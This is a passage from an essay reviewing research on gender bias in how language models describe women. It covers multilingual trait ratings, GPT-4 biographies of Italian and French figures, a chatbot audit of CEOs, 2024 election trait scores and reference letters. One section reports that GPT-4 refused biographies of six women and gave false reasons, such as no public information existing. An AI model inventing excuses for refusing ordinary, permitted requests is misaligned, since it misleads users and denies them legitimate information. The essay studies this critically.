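The Korean prompt is also in some doubt. The preprint's list of examples shows only a placeholder meaning "enter Korean text here". This is probably a mistake in the list, and the later version reports that native speakers reviewed all the prompts.

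### More recent chat models

Newer models can differ from one another more than the OpenAI models did. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese. Each model rated a newly hired "Candidate A" on a 100-item personality questionnaire, given only the person's sex. The main results concern emotionality (fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality), which is not the same as warmth. The questionnaire does not measure looks.

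The gaps between women and men are given here in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary. In people's ratings of themselves, women score higher by 0.98 in the United States and 0.41 in South Korea. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a larger gap in Korean (2.04) than in English (1.49), while GPT-5.2 produced a larger gap in English (1.76) than in Korean (0.93). DeepSeek's model had a gap of 0.11 in Chinese, which could be due to chance.

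These figures don't show that Claude exaggerates the human difference fivefold in Korean. The human numbers come from people describing themselves, and their standard deviation reflects how much people differ, while the model's comes from 400 repetitions of the same prompt. A model that gives nearly the same answer each time has a small standard deviation, which makes even a modest gap look large. The comparison between models has a similar weakness, but the direction of the results is still useful. Changing the language widened the gap in one model and narrowed it in another, so English results alone cannot predict a result for Korean.

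Other evidence suggests that tests in English can miss a problem. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), a study of four models, found larger gender gaps in Persian than in English for professions, academic subjects, colors and sports.

### From women in general to named women

EuroGEST gives good reason to expect that a model writing in Polish or Portuguese associates beauty and empathy with women. This matters most for obscure politicians, because a model may know little about them beyond a first name and an office. EuroGEST doesn't show whether the more specific information a model has about a well-known prime minister outweighs the stereotype. Like other forced-choice tests, it also can't show how often the model would use appearance words in a profile of her.

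*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about the gender they associate with 22 jobs and household roles, and tested eight models on the same roles. The models' answers followed the survey when they were questioned directly, but when they wrote media content in major local languages, they made the people in these roles male much more often. Outside the United States, this shift was much smaller with English prompts. The study covers roles rather than looks or warmth, but it gives strong reason not to use a forced-choice score to predict what a model will write about a particular woman.

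## GPT-4 biographies of Italian and French celebrities

De Cesare (2026), in *Gender biases in GPT-4 short biographies*, examined GPT-4's biographies of 140 well-known people from Italy and France, with 35 women and 35 men from each country. They come from fields such as the arts, science, sport, entertainment and politics. De Cesare counted the forms of their names, not the adjectives, so the results show how often GPT-4's wording marks a person as a woman, but not whether it describes her looks or warmth.

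### Three ways to name a person

In January 2024, De Cesare told GPT-4 that its task was to write informative texts, then asked it for a biography of one person, identified by full name. De Cesare made each request three times, producing 420 texts in total. Completed biographies were usually 300 to 500 words long.

A biographer can call the same astronaut "Samantha Cristoforetti", "Cristoforetti" or "Samantha". Most Italian and French first names show gender, but a surname alone does not. Italian writers can also put the feminine article before a woman's surname, as in "la Loren", but De Cesare left this form out of the main comparison.

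Pronouns and many word endings in Italian and French already show that the person is a woman, so readers of these biographies hardly need a first name for that. The tone of the name probably matters more, since a first name suggests familiarity and a surname suggests distance. De Cesare therefore argues that using surnames mostly for men may make them seem better known and more deserving of respect.

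### A smaller gap than in Wikipedia

Wikipedia has an article on each of the 140 people in their own language, and these articles serve as the human baseline. De Cesare's counts give the following shares of all mentions, leaving out surnames with an article:

| Text | Full name | Surname alone | First name alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, women | 61% | 26% | 13% |
| Wikipedia, men | 27% | 69% | 4% |
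| GPT-4, women | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| GPT-4, men | 32% | 66% | 2% |

GPT-4's biographies show the same pattern as Wikipedia's, but less strongly. The gap in surname-only references is 43 percentage points in Wikipedia's biographies and 25 in GPT-4's. De Cesare also reports Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, as 0.39 for Wikipedia and 0.26 for GPT-4.

In both languages, the gap between how often women and men are mentioned by surname alone is smaller in GPT-4's texts than in Wikipedia. In Italian, surnames alone account for 26 percent of Wikipedia's mentions of women and 79 percent of its mentions of men, compared with 47 and 68 percent in GPT-4's texts. In French, the figures are 26 and 63 percent for Wikipedia and 36 and 64 percent for GPT-4. GPT-4 also rarely used the definite article with a surname, a form that makes up 18 percent of Wikipedia's mentions of the Italian women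 but only 3 percent of GPT-4's.

The difference in length between the two kinds of text could distort this comparison. Every biography opens with the full name, which lowers the surname share more in a text with eight mentions than in one with seventy. Leaving out one opening mention per text raises GPT-4's surname share to about 50 percent for women and 76 percent for men. The gap is then 26 points, still well below the 43 in Wikipedia.

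The odds that a mention used only the first name were 3.5 times as high for women as for men in Wikipedia and 4.0 times as high in GPT-4's biographies. But GPT-4 used a man's first name alone only 31 times, so the difference between the two ratios could easily be chance. First names alone were also rarer overall in GPT-4's biographies than in Wikipedia, and much rarer than on Reddit, where they made up a quarter of mentions of women politicians.

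De Cesare concludes that GPT-4 reproduces the biases in human writing and in some cases amplifies them. The counts for names support the claim that it reproduces these biases, but not the claim that it amplifies them. The evidence for amplification comes mainly from the biographies that GPT-4 did not write.

### First names at work and at home

GPT-4 used the first name alone for 31 of the 64 women and 17 of the 70 men. In men's biographies, first names tend to appear in passages about private life. Adriano Celentano, for example, is "Adriano" in a passage about his marriage and children, while the physicist Enrico Fermi is "Fermi" in an account of his studies. Women's first names appear both in passages about childhood and family and in accounts of their careers. The neurobiologist Rita Levi-Montalcini is "Rita" in an account of how she set up a laboratory at home after Italy's racial laws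 barred Jews from teaching at universities.

This may be the most revealing difference in the study, because it concerns how a text treats a woman's work. It is also the least well measured, since De Cesare gives examples but does not report how many first names appear in each kind of passage.

A few people account for many of the first names. Irène Joliot-Curie has nine of the women's 87, and Ettore Bugatti has nine of the men's 31. A first name can prevent confusion in both cases, because Joliot-Curie shared her surname with her husband and Bugatti is also a make of car. Without these two people, the totals would be 78 for women and 22 for men, so confusion over surnames does not explain the overall gap.

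All the biographies begin with the full name, but De Cesare found that GPT-4 also repeated women's full names at the start of later paragraphs and even in the middle of them, where it is usually obvious who the text is about and a shorter form would do.

### Six women without a biography

GPT-4 wrote all 210 biographies of men. It wrote 99 of 105 for the French women (94 percent) and 93 of 105 for the Italian women (89 percent). The 18 failures were all three attempts for each of six women: Anne Chopinet and Jeanne Lévy from France, and Clara Lollini, Anna Marabini, Emma Strada and Elisabetta Vignotto from Italy. Chopinet and Strada were engineers, and Lévy, Lollini and Marabini were chemists.

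GPT-4 produced a short apology instead of a biography. It wrote that no public information about Marabini was available, and it suggested that the user might have misspelled Chopinet's name. Both explanations were wrong, since each woman has a Wikipedia article. Strada and Vignotto already had English articles before the model's training data ended in September 2021.

Because the same six women failed every time, it is fairer to compare people (six of 70 women and none of 70 men) than texts (18 and none). If six failures were distributed at random among the 140 people, all six would be the same gender about 3 percent of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but six people are a small basis for a general claim about women.

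De Cesare also attributes most of the difference in mentions to these failures. GPT-4 named the women 1,216 times and the men 1,629 times, and De Cesare estimates that a completed biography contains about 20 mentions. But 1,629 mentions in the men's 210 biographies is only about eight each. At that rate, the missing texts explain about 140 of the 413-mention difference. The completed biographies of women named their subject about six times on average, although they were nearly as long as the men's. GPT-4 may have used more pronouns for women, but the study did not count them.

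### Whether fame explains the failures

The men on the list may be more famous than the women, and a model can only write about people it has learned something about. De Cesare did not balance the list by field or match the women and men by fame. The men include Fermi, Luciano Pavarotti and Gérard Depardieu. The women include Sophia Loren and Simone de Beauvoir, but also Marabini and Lollini, who are much less well known. People can have a Wikipedia article without being very famous, and the names of the men on the list appear in Wikipedia's articles almost three times as often as the women's.

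In *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to name the winners of Nobel Prizes and of the Oscars for best actor and best actress. They measured the winners' fame by the number of Google search results. The women who had won Oscars had 17 percent fewer results than the men, while the women who had won Nobel Prizes had 260 percent more.

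The errors varied with fame rather than gender. At its least random setting, GPT-3.5 failed to name 37.5 percent of the best actresses and 29.2 percent of the best actors. For Nobel Prizes, it missed 24.1 percent of the women and 35.2 percent of the men. GPT-4 missed fewer than 5 percent of either gender on both lists, so most of the gap disappeared.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 who had founded various start-ups, using a *Forbes* list of little-known entrepreneurs. It failed to identify 61 percent of the women and 66 percent of the men. It declined to answer more often for men and gave a false name more often for women. De Cesare found the opposite, so GPT-4 does not seem to decline questions about women more often in general.

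De Cesare gave the model a person's name, whereas Rhue and colleagues gave it a company and asked for the founder, so their question did not reveal the founder's gender. Only De Cesare's test could therefore show whether a woman's name itself makes a refusal more likely.

Fame may not explain every gap of this kind. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 newer models, including GPT-5.1, on quotations from 2,968 authors. They chose equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and matched the four groups by number of Google results. The models still identified White authors and male authors more accurately, although even the strongest named the right author for only about a quarter of quotations.

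The models also often omitted a quotation's author when the researchers asked for its context instead, even if the prompt included the author's name. They did this least often for White men. Google results are a rough measure of fame, because they count everyone who shares a name and do not show how often people repeat a particular quotation. But the finding makes it harder to assume that matching for fame would have removed De Cesare's gap entirely.

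The women's professions may also matter. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about thousands of people and things, and counted one as recognized only if the model gave a specific, correct fact that was not in the question. On average, 12 percent of the models recognized an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist, 40 percent recognized a working researcher, and 92 percent recognized a named machine-learning method. Li and Shi argue that models recognize people through distinctively named works rather than credentials.

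That could put engineers and chemists at a disadvantage if their work does not carry their name. André Citroën and Bugatti, both on De Cesare's list of men, had their names on cars. This explanation would apply equally to a little-known male chemist. To test it, one could pair each of the six women with a man from the same field whose Wikipedia article is about as long.

### Refusing or inventing

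GPT-3.5, an older model, did write about some of the women GPT-4 declined to write about. For an earlier study, *Giorgia Meloni, Meloni o la Meloni?*, De Cesare collected 168 biographies of 34 Italian women, including Marabini and Lollini, from the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT in 2023.

De Cesare (2023), in *Assessing the quality of ChatGPT's generated output in light of human-written texts*, notes that the completed biographies in this collection contain invented facts. In one, the actress Eleonora Duse joins the theater company of Ettore Scola in 1881, half a century before Scola, a film director, was born. Rhue and colleagues saw a similar change between the two models. GPT-3.5 always named a founder and was wrong about 95 percent of the time, while GPT-4 often declined to name one.

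GPT-4's refusals may therefore reflect greater caution, and for Marabini a refusal is probably better than a made-up career. But the refusals still leave her out of a source many people use to look someone up. De Cesare points out that developers also train new models on text written by older ones, so an omission could carry over to later models.

### What is known about the adjectives

*Giorgia Meloni, Meloni o la Meloni?*, De Cesare's related work on Italian, lists the meaning of adjectives among the topics worth studying but studies names instead. In a count that excludes first names, GPT-3.5 used the surname alone in 48 percent of its mentions of women, compared with 24 percent in Wikipedia. The surname with an article, as in *la Meloni*, made up 6 percent of mentions in GPT-3.5's texts and 19 percent in Wikipedia. De Cesare describes the model's usage as more up to date than Wikipedia's,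 which fits the narrower gap in GPT-4's biographies. But the study included no men, so it cannot show whether GPT-3.5 treated women and men alike.

The 2023 study of text quality deals with punctuation and the structure of the biographies. *LLM referential chain generation* (De Cesare, 2025) examines how 30 of GPT-4's Italian biographies refer back to their subject, for example with a name or a pronoun. TU Dresden's *New publication* (2026) describes a 2026 book on AI-generated Italian as an overview of the language's main features and does not mention gender.

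De Cesare printed two of GPT-4's biographies, partly to show how long they are. The one about the Italian politician Laura Boldrini, written in English, mentions her "relentless advocacy", "strong principles" and "uncompromising stances", but does not mention her looks. It calls her one of Italy's "most influential women", a kind of gender label that also appears in chatbot answers about female chief executives. The biography of the poet Alda Merini praises her "extraordinary talent" and does not describe her appearance either. Two examples cannot show how often appearance or warmth words occur.

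Those words would be fairly easy to count, because De Cesare and two colleagues have published the GPT-4 biographies and the Wikipedia texts. The Wikipedia texts could again serve as the human baseline, although the women and men would first have to be matched by profession.

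## Chatbot answers about chief executives and presidential candidates

Two larger projects have tested how chat models describe real people. In an audit of answers about chief executives, collected in late 2025, the models often called a woman a "female CEO" or the "first woman" in a post, but rarely mentioned a man's gender. In the other project, researchers asked 12 models about Kamala Harris, Joe Biden and Donald Trump during the 2024 US election campaign, and covered some warmth and competence words. Neither project counted appearance words, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted them in chat models' open-ended descriptions of named women, in any language.

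### Eight questions about 183 executives

Russell Reynolds Associates, a firm that advises companies on choosing their leaders, published the audit in *How The Story Gets Told* (2026). The firm worked with EqualVoice, an initiative of the Swiss media group Ringier that aims to make women more visible in the media.

The two organizations listed 183 chief executives from 11 company rankings and stock indexes, including the Fortune 500, the FTSE 100 and the Nikkei 225. For each index, they included all the women then in office, some who had recently left, and about as many men from a similar mix of industries. Everyone on the list has run a large company, which removes one of the main problems with comparing real women and men. The women and men may still differ in fame and time in the job.

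The models were GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic. Each question was about one executive, identified by name. The eight questions covered:

- who the person is
- what they are best known for
- their main achievements
- their leadership style
- their reputation and influence in the industry
- any strategic innovations
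- the background that helped them succeed
- any negative press or controversy

An automated system collected 8,096 answers. The EqualVoice-Assistant, an AI tool that looks for stereotypes in text, then flagged 2,647 passages. Staff at Russell Reynolds Associates read all of these and removed 1,200, including polite filler that the tool had wrongly flagged as bias. They sorted the remaining 1,447 into four categories.

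The table gives each category's share of those 1,447 instances. The last two columns are estimates that assume half the answers were about women.

| Category | Example | Share, women | Share, men | Instances per 100 answers about women | Instances per 100 answers about men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender labels | "female CEO" | 38% | none | 14 | 0 |
| "First woman" framing | "shattering the glass ceiling" | 29% | under 1% | 10 | under 1 |
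| Gendered traits | "nurturing" | 27% | 5% | 10 | 2 |
| Personal life | a mention of marriage | 1% | 1% | under 1 | under 1 |

At most about 14 percent of answers about women contain a gender label, and the share is lower if some answers contain several. The 38 percent figure is easy to misread as this share. The audit's headline figure can be misread in a similar way. Russell Reynolds Associates reports that confirmed instances represent 18 percent of all outputs, but this is the number of instances divided by the number of answers. An answer that calls someone a "female CEO" and also praises her for breaking barriers could count twice.

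Even so, women account for 94 percent of the instances. The rate is about 34 per 100 answers for women and about 2 per 100 for men.

### "Female CEO" and "first woman"

The result for gender labels is the most convincing because it depends least on judgment. A phrase like "male CEO" is easy to find, and the reviewers confirmed no such label for any man. Russell Reynolds Associates argues that calling a woman a "female CEO" implies that an ordinary CEO is a man.

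Part of this has a more innocent explanation, which is that people often mention whatever is unusual about a person, and women hold only about a tenth of chief executive posts, according to the firm. But a reader who asks about a named woman usually knows she is a woman, and the pronouns in the answer show it anyway. Labeling her as a woman therefore adds little information in most sentences, and it takes the place of a more useful description, such as her industry.

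"First woman" framing is harder to judge, because the statement is often true. If someone is the first woman to run a large carmaker, a model asked what she is best known for would give a poor answer if it left this out. There is also no equivalent description for a man who runs a company that only men have run, so a large gap in this category would appear even if the models treated everyone alike.

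Russell Reynolds Associates accepts mentions of a real "first" but objects to answers that use gender as the reason an achievement is impressive, or that dwell on pioneer status at the expense of results. The firm considers this framing more harmful than the labels. The distinction is reasonable, but the published figures do not separate brief factual mentions from answers built around the woman's gender, so they cannot show how much of the 29 percent is a problem.

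One way to test whether mentioning that a woman was a "first" does harm would be to measure how much of each answer is about business results. If answers about women included the "first" and still covered as many deals, products and profits as answers about men, the extra fact would do little harm. The audit similarly suggests that companies using chatbots check whether a model uses more adjectives for women and more verbs and figures for men, but it gives no results from such a check.

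### Traits, family and looks

The audit's category of gendered traits comes closest to warmth words. Its examples include "nurturing", "empathetic" and "collaborative", but also "emotional", which does not mean warm. The audit does not give separate counts for these words.

The definition also leaves room for reviewer bias. It counts "empathetic" only when the word is "gender-coded" and "collaborative" only when the answer frames it as feminine, and it excludes neutral descriptions of leadership. Even if the models called equal numbers of women and men "collaborative", a reviewer who knew the executives' names might see a stereotype in the answers about women and an ordinary leadership style in the answers about men. The result would then look like bias in the models. The gap of 27 to 5 percent may well reflect a real difference in wording, but it depends on reviewers' judgment. Counting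 every use of "empathetic" for both genders and calculating an odds ratio would show whether the models use the word more often for women.

The results for personal life go against the claim. Mentions of spouses, marriage and family made up about 1 percent of the instances for each gender, or perhaps 14 or 15 mentions for women in some 4,000 answers. The older models in the University of Copenhagen research, by contrast, often linked women politicians to words about their family status. Some of the difference is due to the questions, most of which asked about work. A request for a full biography would probably produce more mentions of spouses and children.

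Appearance is not one of the categories. The reviewers sorted the instances after confirming them, and the published shares add up to about 100 percent, so there was no large remainder of other material. If the models had often commented on women's clothes or hair, and the tool had detected it, the reviewers would probably have created a category for looks. This suggests that such comments are rare when people ask chatbots about an executive's career. The evidence is weak, though, because the reviewers could have put a few remarks about looks under traits or personal details, and nobody has published a count.

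The audit also has no category for competence words, so if the models called men "strategic" or "visionary" more often, it would not have recorded this unless the tool flagged it as a stereotype.

### How far to trust the counts

The number of answers does not match the description of the audit. Five models answering eight questions about 183 people would produce 7,320 answers, 776 fewer than the reported total. The surplus is exactly 97 sets of eight questions, so the system may have repeated some runs, or the original list may have been longer. Russell Reynolds Associates does not explain the difference. The surplus is less than a tenth of the answers, so it cannot account for a gap of this size, but it makes the audit harder to repeat.

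A more important weakness is that the reviewers read only the passages the tool had flagged, so nobody checked how much it missed. The reviewers removed 45 percent of the flagged passages, which shows that the tool raises many false alarms.

At least 5,449 answers contained no flagged passage. If the tool missed a stereotype in one in 20 of them, and every missed stereotype was about a man, the women's share of all instances would fall from 94 to about 79 percent. For the genders to be level, the tool would have to have missed a stereotype about a man in nearly a quarter of the unflagged answers. That seems very unlikely, so the direction of the result is probably right even if the 94 percent is too high. Reading a random sample of the unflagged answers would have given a better estimate than this rough calculation.

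The tool's origin in news publishing is another reason for caution. Chia (2026) explains in *How Ringier's EqualVoice promotes gender equality in news coverage* that Ringier built the tool into its newsrooms' publishing system, where it checks over 32,000 articles a month. Chatbot answers differ in style from news articles, which is why the tool wrongly flagged chatbot politeness as bias. If it also detects stereotypes about women better than stereotypes about men, the count for men will be too low.

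Russell Reynolds Associates advises companies to replace a woman's name with a male peer's and see whether the sentence now feels out of place. The firm does not report testing the tool this way. Running it on answers with the names and pronouns swapped would show whether its results depend on the wording or on the person's gender.

The audit has no separate results for the five models. Russell Reynolds Associates calls the patterns consistent across models, but the full report adds that their frequency varied by provider. An average over the five models could hide large differences, with one model producing most of the instances and another almost none. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) reports differences between models in an inclusivity score, though that score does not measure descriptions of executives. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.065 for women and 0.275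 for men, a significant difference. The differences for Llama 4 Scout (0.158 and 0.198) and Grok 4.1 Fast (0.075 and 0.085) were not significant.

Both organizations also have an interest in the result. Russell Reynolds Associates sells advice on choosing chief executives, and its report follows the findings with recommendations on succession planning. The firm had joined EqualVoice's network of supporting companies in January 2025, according to Ringier's *Greater visibility of women in the media*, before the audit began. The report also recommends the EqualVoice-Assistant to companies that use chatbots to write about leaders. Ringier's *Leadership transition* (2026) gives September 2026 as the tool's public launch date for companies. These interests don't make the counts wrong, but the people who decided what counted as bias worked for organizations that benefit from finding it, and the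 report doesn't include the complete answers for outsiders to check.

### No comparison with the press

Russell Reynolds Associates calls the models a "bias amplifier", but the audit does not compare their answers with what people write about the same executives. People may use the labels just as often, or more often.

For *Time to Tell a Different Story* (2025), Russell Reynolds Associates had already worked with the communications agency Burson to analyze more than 20,000 news articles about almost 750 chief executives. HRreview's *Women CEOs branded ‘too ambitious’ yet ‘lacking ambition’* reports that the articles discussed ambition 73 percent more often for women than for men. They were also 2.1 times as likely to describe women as overly ambitious. *The AI Gender Gap Isn’t Appearing in Leadership Ranks* (McShane and Pye, 2026) reports that the press was twice as likely to call men "innovators".

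The press study measured ambition and innovation, so its figures do not overlap with the audit's four categories of labels, firsts, traits and personal life. Connecting the two studies would be fairly simple because Ringier designed its tool for news articles. The researchers could run it on the 20,000 articles they already have and compare the rate of labels like "female CEO" with the rate in the chatbots' answers.

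Researchers could also count "innovator" in the answers, since one of the eight questions asked whether the executive was known for strategic innovations. If the models used the word twice as often for men as for women, they would match the press. A larger ratio would show that the models amplify the press's gap, which is evidence on competence words that the audit lacks.

### Trait scores for Harris, Biden and Trump

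For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put over 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which their developers have since replaced. Most of the models could not search the internet. The researchers used the developers' programming interfaces instead of the public chatbots, which can behave differently, and told the models to answer in no more than 100 words.

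One group of questions asked which candidate was the most compassionate, likable, competent and so on, for 27 descriptions. Models answer in sentences, so the researchers had another model, GPT-4o mini, convert each answer into five numbers between 0 and 1. These show how closely the answer matches "Trump", "Harris", "Biden", "Other" and "Unsure". The researchers then dropped "Other" and "Unsure" and rescaled the rest to add up to 100:

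Harris's share = 100 × Harris ÷ (Trump + Harris + Biden)

The researchers averaged the shares over 11 of the models and over different versions of each question, some of which began with a statement about the user, such as "I am a Democrat".

Harris scored high on "compassionate" and "honorable", and low on "corrupt", "divisive" and "principled". Trump scored high on "divisive", "charismatic", "temperamental" and "corrupt", and low on "compassionate", "collaborative" and "diplomatic". Biden scored higher than both on "collaborative", "diplomatic", "pragmatic" and "principled". Harris and Trump scored about the same on "likable", "competent", "qualified" and "trustworthy".

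The result for "compassionate", a warmth word, fits the claim, but the result for "likable" does not, and the candidate rated most collaborative and diplomatic was a man. The averages also don't indicate that the models rated Harris as less competent than Trump.

The rescaling can make a slight preference look strong. For example, if the average scores for a word were 0.05 for Trump, 0.15 for Harris, 0.05 for Biden and 0.75 for "Unsure", Harris's rescaled share would be 60 out of 100, although the models mostly declined to choose. In the actual results, "Other" and "Unsure" made up over 40 percent of the total score for every trait. The models avoided answering most often for "weak", "incompetent" and "ethical". GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus declined most, and Perplexity's search-based model declined least by a wide margin.

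The researchers suspect that safety training affected some of the answers. All three candidates had middling scores for "weak" and "fragile", despite the public debate about Biden's age. If developers trained the models to avoid such judgments, the scores would partly reflect that training rather than what the models had learned about the candidates.

### After Harris's nomination

Biden left the race on July 21. The researchers added Harris to their questions two days later, so they have no scores for her from before his withdrawal. They compare the two weeks up to August 5, the date they give for her nomination, with the 14 weeks after it.

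Biden's share fell for every trait except "incompetent". Because the three shares always add up to 100, the points he lost had to go to the others:

| Who gained most of what Biden lost | Traits |
|---|---|
| Harris | authoritative, charismatic, compassionate, diplomatic, likable, popular, pragmatic, strategic, weak |
| Trump | competent, decisive, qualified, tenacious, trustworthy |
| Both about equally | effective, fragile |

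Some of this resembles the familiar stereotype, with Harris gaining on "compassionate" and "likable" and Trump on "competent" and "decisive". On "qualified", Harris's and Biden's shares both fell, and Trump gained what they lost. Cen and colleagues point out that Harris would more naturally have inherited Biden's scores on these traits, since they belonged to the same party.

The whole list of words is much more mixed than "likable" and "competent," which alone would suggest a clear gender pattern. "Authoritative" and "strategic" describe leadership and ability, and both moved toward Harris. "Trustworthy" moved toward Trump, although it has more to do with good intentions than with ability.

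If Biden no longer appears in the answers about who is most likable, Harris's share of those answers can rise without any model describing her more positively.

It is unclear whether the nomination contributed to the changes. Eight of the 11 models had no internet access, so they could not have retrieved news of it. The researchers quote one answer from before September 3 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet still stated that Harris was not the Democratic nominee.

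Changes to the models are another possible cause. Perplexity switched to a different version of its model around September 3, and GPT-4o received an update around October 2. Several Claude and GPT models also changed abruptly on September 3 for no known reason. All these changes fall in the longer period, so they could have shifted its averages. Cen and colleagues say that the comparison cannot show what the nomination caused.

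### One woman among three candidates

Harris was the only woman of the three. She was also the only one who had not been president, and she was not of the same party as Trump. A simple model shows why the scores cannot isolate the effect of her gender. Suppose a candidate's share for "compassionate" is the sum of a starting value and the effects of being a woman (*w*), being a Democrat (*d*) and having been president (*p*):

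- Trump = start + *p*
- Biden = start + *d* + *p*
- Harris = start + *w* + *d*

Biden's share minus Trump's gives *d*, the effect of party. Harris's share minus Biden's gives *w* − *p*, the effect of being a woman minus the effect of having been president. If Harris is 20 points ahead of Biden, being a woman may raise the share by 20 points, having been president may lower it by 20 points, or each may account for part of the gap. More questions, more models or more days would not separate the two effects, because every answer would still concern the same three people.

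The candidates also differ in age, race, policies and personality, which makes the problem worse. Even the estimate for party would be wrong if the models described Trump as less compassionate than a typical Republican.

Party could plausibly explain at least some of the scores. In Andrich and Domahidi's analysis of Facebook comments, being a Democrat raised a politician's empathy score about twice as much as being a woman. A similar association between Democrats and empathy could be the main reason Harris scored higher than Trump on "compassionate". Biden, also a Democrat, is a fairer comparison, but the results are mixed because he scored higher than Harris on "collaborative" and "diplomatic".

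A better test would be to ask chatbots the same questions about many women and men from both parties who hold the same office, such as senators. The effect of gender would then be the average difference between women and men of the same party, and no single politician could determine the result. The audit of chief executives also avoids depending on any one person, which is an advantage over the election study, although the audit counts words less carefully.

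*ParlAI Vote* (2025) adds some evidence on warmth from the reverse task, in which GPT-4o guessed the gender of members of the European Parliament from their speeches. When it guessed wrong, it had often taken "emotional", "personal" or "empathetic" language as a sign that the speaker was a woman. It answered "female" in all 33 wrong guesses linked to women's rights.

### Words about looks

The most relevant recent evidence on appearance concerns unnamed women. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) examines sentences that models wrote for natural language inference, a task in which a program must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models received a sentence and wrote one that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that might or might not be true. The researchers then used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find the words in the new sentences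 most strongly associated with female and male terms.

In the models' sentences, female terms appeared with "bikini", "dress", "heels", "makeup" and "nails", and also with domestic words such as "baking" and "sewing". Male terms appeared with words about work and violence, such as "workers" and "soldiers". The study uses sentences that people had earlier written for the same task as a baseline. In those, female terms appeared with "mascara", "lipstick", "makeup" and "dresses". The associations in the models' sentences were therefore much like those in people's, and the word lists do not clearly show that the models exaggerated them.

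A word needed only three joint appearances to qualify for these lists, and the sentences describe everyday scenes. A model that describes an unnamed woman in a bikini may not mention clothes when asked about a finance minister.

Image generators are a cruder example, again without named women. Lea Eberle of EqualVoice described tests by Ringier, Microsoft and the IMD business school in which almost all the pictures for "business woman" showed a young white woman with an open shirt in a sexy pose. Chia reports that the prompt "CEO" produced white men over 40 nearly every time. These results are a poor guide to what a chatbot would write, because text can leave out the body and clothes that a picture has to show.

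Cen and colleagues have already published the data needed for a proper count. They also asked their models for the ten adjectives most commonly associated with each candidate. With 12 models, 22 versions of the question and 113 days, there could be almost 30,000 lists about Harris. None of the study's four analyses counts the words in them. Many of the lists will be nearly identical, because the researchers set most of the models to vary their answers as little as possible. Because the question is about common associations, a model may also report a candidate's public reputation rather than describe the person. Still, a simple search would show whether "beautiful" or "stylish" ever appears for Harris, and whether any word about looks appears for Trump or Biden.

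Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by the AI company xAI's Grok models, would make an even better source. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) compares 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments, one from each encyclopedia. The study measures political leaning, not gendered wording, but the same pairs provide a long AI-written article about each woman or man in office and a human-written one to compare it with. Earlier researchers found that Grokipedia derives much of its content from Wikipedia, so a larger gender gap in appearance words in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia would be fairly direct evidence that the model had added to the bias in its source.

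## Letters, biographies and stories about invented people

Matched pairs avoid the problem of comparing real people with different careers. In the strictest version, the only one that holds a person's whole record constant, a model receives the same record twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's.

Many studies with paired names give the model only a name, an age and a job, and let it invent the rest. Suppose a model writes that Joseph, a doctor, runs a surgical department, while Kelly, also a doctor, volunteers at a clinic. Joseph's text will contain more words about leadership, but those words fit the career the model gave him. This is still a gender difference, and probably a harmful one, but it reflects both the life stories the model invented and the words it used to describe them.

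Wan and colleagues hold the person's record constant in one of their two experiments on reference letters. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) does the same for German résumés, and *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) does so for personal conflicts. In the other experiments described here on biographies, reviews and stories, the model invents the person.

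### Reference letters in 2023

The letters for Kelly and Joseph are an example of the looser design. Wan and colleagues had ChatGPT write 120 letters from prompts that gave only a name, gender, age and occupation. That is too few letters to compare single words, so they counted words in nine categories. The table gives the odds ratios for these categories in both directions.

| Word category | Men's odds ÷ women's | Women's odds ÷ men's |
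|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Agentic | 1.18 | 0.85 |
| Ability | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| Leadership | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Standout | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Professional | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Communal | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| Feminine | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| Personal | 0.84 | 1.19 |

Every category except "professional" differs in the direction the stereotype predicts, but the differences are modest. If a man's letter contained ten communal words, a woman's letter of the same length would contain about eleven. Wan and colleagues present this as a preliminary test and give no measure of uncertainty for the ratios. None of the nine categories is specifically about looks.

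In their second experiment, the controlled one, they took biographies from Wikipedia and changed the names and gendered words to give each a female and a male version. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 letters from these biographies, and Alpaca, an open model, wrote 4,228. The original biographies described real people, including performers, so the letters are closer to descriptions of public figures than most texts about invented people are.

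Some of the words most typical of the women's letters are about looks. ChatGPT's lists of ten nouns and ten adjectives for women include "beauty" and "stunning", and Alpaca's include "beauty", "beautiful" and "grace". The men's lists have no clear equivalent, although ChatGPT's includes "charming". Wan and colleagues do not report how often these words occur, and a letter about a singer might use "stunning" to describe her performance rather than her face. The words are therefore only weak evidence of an appearance gap.

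Single words are an even poorer measure of warmth. In ChatGPT's letters, "warm" and "emotional" are typical of women, but "kind" and "generous" are typical of men.

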